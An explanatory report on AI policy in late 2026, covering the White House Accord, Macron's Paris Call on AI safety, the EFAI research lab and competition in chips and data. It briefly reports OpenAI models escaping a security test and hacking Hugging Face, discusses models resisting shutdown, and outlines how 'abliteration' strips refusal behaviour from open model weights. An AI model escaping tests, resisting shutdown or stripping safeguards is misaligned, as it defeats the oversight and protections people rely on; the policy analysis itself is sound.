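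Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". A leading AI company has something to gain if its rivals slow down, so a regulator should be wary of its advice. But Amodei also asked for outside evaluators inside his own company, which is a real concession if they are free to publish their findings.

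Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, praised her directness about the dangers but said Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He said it also had no credible plan for a company that couldn't show its system would stay under human control. Her plan depends on the labs wanting to slow down and includes no way to deal with one that refuses, as Zuckerberg's comments suggested Meta might.

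Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, questioned whether Europe could leave frontier development to others. In her view, Europe needs enough expertise in models and hardware to keep its advantage in applying AI. The same expertise matters for safety, because people who have never trained a large model will find it harder to judge what a developer says about one.

### Macron's appeal of 22 September

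Macron drew the opposite conclusion from von der Leyen's remark about frontier technology. Six days after her speech, he called for an alternative that would depend on neither the United States nor China, according to the headline of AFP's *Macron pede um modelo alternativo de IA* (2026). The Portuguese word *modelo*, like the English "model", could mean an AI system or a way of developing and governing the technology.

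In June Macron had put cooperation with Washington first and treated more money for French AI as the fallback. His September appeal put more emphasis on the money, though he had not given up on the proposed platform.

Excluding China makes independence much more expensive. A French company can already download a Chinese model and run it on its own servers, but the model can have hidden behaviour that is hard to find by testing. Avoiding that risk means training a model in Europe or with partners such as Canada, probably still on American-designed chips.

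### The White House Accord

On 29 September, a week after Macron's appeal, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just machines that surpass humans. Trump told federal agencies in an executive order that day to adopt the term without changing the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

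The practical details came later. According to The Straits Times, the president's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

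The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors normally compare what a company does with a written rule, but until the end of January they may have little to work from except each company's own policies, which differ. The arrangement could still become useful if the standards are demanding and the auditors can report a failure without losing the contract.

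This was a substantial change for an administration that had opposed binding safety rules, and it brought American policy a little closer to the AI Act. But the reported commitments are between American companies and their own government, and no ally is known to be involved.

| What Europeans wanted at Évian | What the accord and task force provide |
|---|---|
| Dependable access to frontier models | No reported commitment |
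| Independent evaluators working together across borders | Outside auditors, hired by each company |
| Common standards among democracies | Minimum standards for six American companies' internal controls |
| Shared information about security risks | Incident reports from developers, with no reported duty to inform allies |

European users may still benefit, since a company that improves its controls for an American audit will probably use them for customers everywhere. They would benefit more if European officials could read the audit results. The AI Act already lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents it needs to check compliance, which could include an auditor's report on a model sold in Europe.

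## October to December: the Paris Call and Europe's own AI projects

On 9 November, six weeks after Trump signed his accord with American AI companies, Macron held a meeting on the dangers of advanced AI. About 50 people took part, some at the Élysée and others by video. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported beforehand that he had invited practitioners, researchers and industrialists under the label "Global Tech Thinkers".

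*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined by video. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, also joined by video, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part too.

Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities, which Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reported in English:

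- better independent and public assessment of the risks of the most advanced models;
- better sharing of alerts after a serious incident;
- accountability for the developers of those models.

"Everyone" was too strong if he meant written commitments, since Bessent's government signed nothing. Other governments and some companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration the Élysée published that evening.

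### What the signatories promised

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the declaration as a continuation of earlier work, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and "the G7 Evian AI meeting". The signatories "commit" to some things and only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others. The table follows the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

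| Subject | Commitments | Weaker statements |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A common framework for evaluating frontier models; publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format; a public repository | The international network of testing institutes "can play" a role in making results comparable |
| Accountability | Compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities; disclosure of models' abilities, limits and known risks; shutdown mechanisms | The law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage; removing a model's safeguards is a risk |
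| Alerts | Information sharing and early warning; confidential channels for whistleblowers | It would be valuable to classify incidents in the same way and to explore a "cooperation mechanism" |

The signatories want testing to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The Paris Call covers more than the list the G7 digital ministers made in May, which included only dangers from malicious users.

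A standard format would make published results easier to compare. But the companies and governments promise to publish only "non-sensitive" findings and do not say who decides what is sensitive. They have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, though a company could also use the exception to hide an embarrassing result.

Developers also agreed to support testing by qualified outsiders, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets some outsiders test its models can probably meet this without changing anything.

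#### Shutdown mechanisms

Developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". Anthropic had shown in June that it could switch off a model for all its customers within hours. The more important part of the promise covers training and internal use, before a model is released. OpenAI's models were at that stage in July when they broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face. Both companies have now signed the declaration.

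A shutdown mechanism for such a model has to work even if the model tries to avoid being shut down. Engineers can put the controls on a separate system that the model cannot change and that can cut its network connection, cancel its passwords and stop the chips it runs on. They also need a way to detect problems, or they will shut the model down too late.

The developers did not agree on when they would use the switch. A company could build one and keep a misbehaving model running because a release was due, without breaking its promise. The words "within their control" also exclude any model whose weights the developer has published.

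This is why the signatories mention "abliteration", a way of removing a downloaded model's safeguards. The user gives the model some requests that it refuses and others that it answers, and compares its average internal activity for the two sets. The difference is a pattern associated with refusing. Editing the weights so that the model can no longer produce this pattern stops it from refusing. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that this worked on 13 open chat models, with little effect on their other abilities.

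Developers only "acknowledge" the risk from abliteration and add that open models benefit research and safety work. Stronger language would have been awkward for Mistral, which publishes many of its models, and for Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models.

#### Liability and alerts

The governments that signed the Paris Call recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. If a French company's tool, built on an American model, wiped a Dutch hospital's records, the hospital would need to know whom to sue and in which country. The three EU members that signed have therefore accepted the need for a law on AI liability, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 but dropped in 2025.

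The French government had just accused Iran of an October attack on the refrigeration systems of about 700 supermarkets and other shops, which spoiled food and started fires. Open Magazine does not connect the attack with AI, but the attack illustrates the case for faster alerts. If the first shops affected had told the authorities within minutes, other chains might have disconnected their systems in time.

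Everyone would also have to agree on which AI incidents count as serious. The EU's code of practice already sets deadlines for reporting them, but the Paris Call does not, and its signatories have not yet agreed on how to categorize incidents.

### Who signed

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as of the day of the meeting and says the list was still open. The Dutch government published a longer list of countries the next morning.

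| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

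It is unclear whether Sakana withdrew or the Dutch government left it out by mistake. The Canadian text also omits "verification" from a list of areas where the participants want quick results, perhaps because Ottawa used an earlier draft.

According to the Dutch list, four of the G7's seven members had signed. The United States, Germany and Italy had not, nor had the EU as an institution. The German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn therefore accepted commitments that their governments had not endorsed. None of the five partner countries at Évian had signed either.

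The companies that signed were closer to the group that met in June. Counting Sakana, eight of the 12 invited to the lunch signed, and Microsoft and Hugging Face also signed. Google, Meta, Salesforce and the Indian company Sarvam did not. Google's absence matters most, because a common testing framework without Google DeepMind leaves out one of the three leading developers. China had not signed, and no Chinese developer is on either list.

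Google does not object to voluntary pledges in general. By early December it had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that followed a meeting in Scotland with King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed. Google had also joined the White House Accord, so it may have preferred other texts to Macron's.

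### Who checks?

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considered the Paris Call too weak, and she noted that the companies had not agreed on any shared limits on risk. In September 2025, CeSIA had helped launch an appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, so it was judging the Paris Call by a demanding standard.

The criticism is right, because the signatories gave no organisation the job of checking compliance and set no penalties, deadlines or date for a progress report. They promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise requires nothing of a company in a country without such standards. In the EU, the standards include the AI Act, which the Commission can already enforce.

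The lack of shared limits would remain a problem even if every company published its test results honestly. Suppose two developers both report that outsiders got past their safeguards in 4 percent of attempts to plan an attack on a bank. One could judge this acceptable and release its model while the other held its model back, and both would have kept their word. At Seoul in 2024, companies had at least promised to set their own limits.

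Supporters of the Paris Call can reply that governments need comparable tests before they set sensible limits, and that some of the companies would not have backed a tougher text. The argument about tests is convincing for new dangers that are hard to measure. It would be more convincing overall if the signatories had set a date for moving from tests to limits.

Publicity may push companies to keep their promises. A promise to build a shutdown mechanism is specific enough for a journalist, an employee or a court to ask about later. The whistleblower channels could be the most useful part, since staff are usually the first to know when a company has broken a promise. Governments would have to create those channels, and some would have to change the law to stop employers from punishing people who use them.

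### How close is this to Macron's platform?

In June, Macron proposed a permanent platform where democracies would agree on common standards and share security findings. The Paris Call covers the same subjects, and its signatories commit to "a structured framework for cooperation". By early December, this was the closest his proposal had come to producing a result.

However, the signatories did not create a platform. They recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Five months earlier, in June, Macron had told reporters that leaders had already agreed to build one. The declaration does not set out a secretariat, budget or next meeting, and the signatories have no agreed tests.

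Macron had also wanted the members to be democracies, but the signatories include Bahrain, a monarchy that Freedom House rates "not free". Companies signed alongside governments, which helps with practical matters such as shutdown switches but lets the companies help write the commitments they will have to keep.

The declaration also does not address access to American models, the issue that made the Évian lunch tense. The signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", but the United States, the only government that had cut off allies' access in June, did not sign. Bessent's presence still has some significance, because the administration sent a cabinet member to discuss global governance of AI after rejecting it in February.

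The work may continue in the G20. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute during the meeting. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and to advance work on international standards. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would matter more than the Paris Call but be much harder to reach.

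### EFAI, a shared research laboratory

On 2 December Macron hosted the Tech Creators summit in Paris, together with a seminar of the French and Dutch governments. The subject was how Europe could build more of its own technology. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Christophe Fouquet of ASML and Roland Busch of the German engineering company Siemens attended a working session at the Élysée.

The main public project was the European Future AI Initiative, or EFAI. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founders, with the European Commission. They plan to combine public computing power and private investment in a new research laboratory. Germany and Italy joined EFAI although they had not signed the Paris Call.

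The private partners have promised an initial €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that total initial funding is more than €1 billion and that the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, when Macron is due to leave office.

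The private money comes to €160 million a year, and the five-year total is less than half of what Mistral raised in a single round in 2025. The computing time may be worth more to researchers. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, gives it as 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. A rough calculation shows what that would allow:

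- 100 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 11,400 chips running day and night.
- If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, they would do 1.4 × 10^26 operations in a year.

A model trained with all of that would use 14 times the computation at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. On H100s, EFAI would need its entire allowance for three and a half years to match the computation used for a model that was already old when the project began. Newer chips would shorten that considerably, though American companies will be using them too.

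EFAI therefore has little chance of catching up by copying the American method at a smaller scale, and its founders seem to know this. Le Fil IA reports that the laboratory will be open and non-profit and will study new designs, such as models of the physical world. While a language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, a physical-world model learns to predict what will happen next in a room or a factory, such as where a box will land if a robot drops it. European manufacturers have a lot of data and experience that could help with this.

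Researching new designs is a better use of a small budget than training another chatbot, but most new designs fail. According to Telecompaper, EFAI aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, but it can't do that for a hospital or bank in the next few years. If it finds a better design and publishes it, American companies with far more chips could be the first to use it at full scale, and Europe might still depend on foreign providers.

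EFAI would also differ from the EU's planned gigafactories, which have to find paying customers. It would give researchers free computing time, so they could try ideas that no customer wants yet.

### The eight groups and Macron's appeal

Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, also announced that eight large European groups would work together on AI projects, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) lists Mistral, Airbus and BMW among them, and its Spanish edition adds ASML. ASML already owns part of Mistral, which would gain from industrial customers who can tell it what they need.

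Euronews reported that the projects could yield up to €150 billion a year. That is more than BMW's 2024 revenue of about €142 billion, and roughly 0.8 percent of the EU's economic output. The figure probably includes savings and sales across many industries, and it is an upper limit rather than a forecast. It is a poor basis for judging the agreement until the companies publish what each project would cost and who would pay.

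The same evening, the Élysée published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), which has sections on industrial projects, "conditions for success" and joint action. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the Paris Call on AI safety of 9 November.

Closing the conference, Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate, and that they could win the race. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he wanted more public and private money for AI. He also warned companies not to replace junior employees with language models. A law firm that stops hiring trainees saves money immediately, but in ten years it may have too few experienced lawyers to check the models' output.

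On 9 November he wanted developers to anticipate and control the risks of their technology, but on 2 December he was talking about a race. The two positions are compatible as long as Europe is behind, because its developers can move faster without being the first to reach the most dangerous abilities. They would conflict if Mistral or EFAI came close to the frontier and had to delay a model for testing while an American rival released its own. Mistral has at least signed the Paris Call, but EFAI does not exist yet and so has made no such promise.

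Public money will be the harder part of the appeal to secure, because Macron leaves office in a few months and the next EU budget does not start until 2028. Private investors have been more willing to pay for data centres in France, including SoftBank's, than for European AI models to run in them.

### Competition for chips, computing and data

Two days after the Tech Creators summit, the G7's competition authorities met in Paris to discuss "key inputs" into AI, meaning what a developer needs to build a model. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the French authority hosted the meeting with the economy ministry's directorate for competition and consumer affairs.

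The G7 authorities had already warned in Rome in October 2024 that a few companies' control of chips, computing power and data could shut out competitors. The French authority had gone into more detail in an opinion that June. It was concerned about chips partly because so many developers depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers have to adapt and retest programs written for CUDA before they can move to another company's chips, so a cheaper rival may not win the sale.

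Computing power raises a similar problem. Free credits from a large cloud company help a start-up to get going, but also lead it to build everything around that company's services. Some cloud companies also invest in AI developers and compete with them. Companies that already run popular services have an advantage in data. Google owns YouTube, for example, while a new European developer has to collect video elsewhere or pay for it.

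Unlike the signatories of the Paris Call, competition authorities can already investigate and fine companies under national or EU law, without a new G7 agreement. Sharing evidence still helps when the same company operates in all seven countries.

More competition would make AI cheaper for Europeans and give developers such as Mistral a better chance. It would do less about the danger that worried governments in June, because Nvidia's main rivals in AI chips are also American. Even if AMD took half of Nvidia's sales in France, Washington could still stop both companies' exports.
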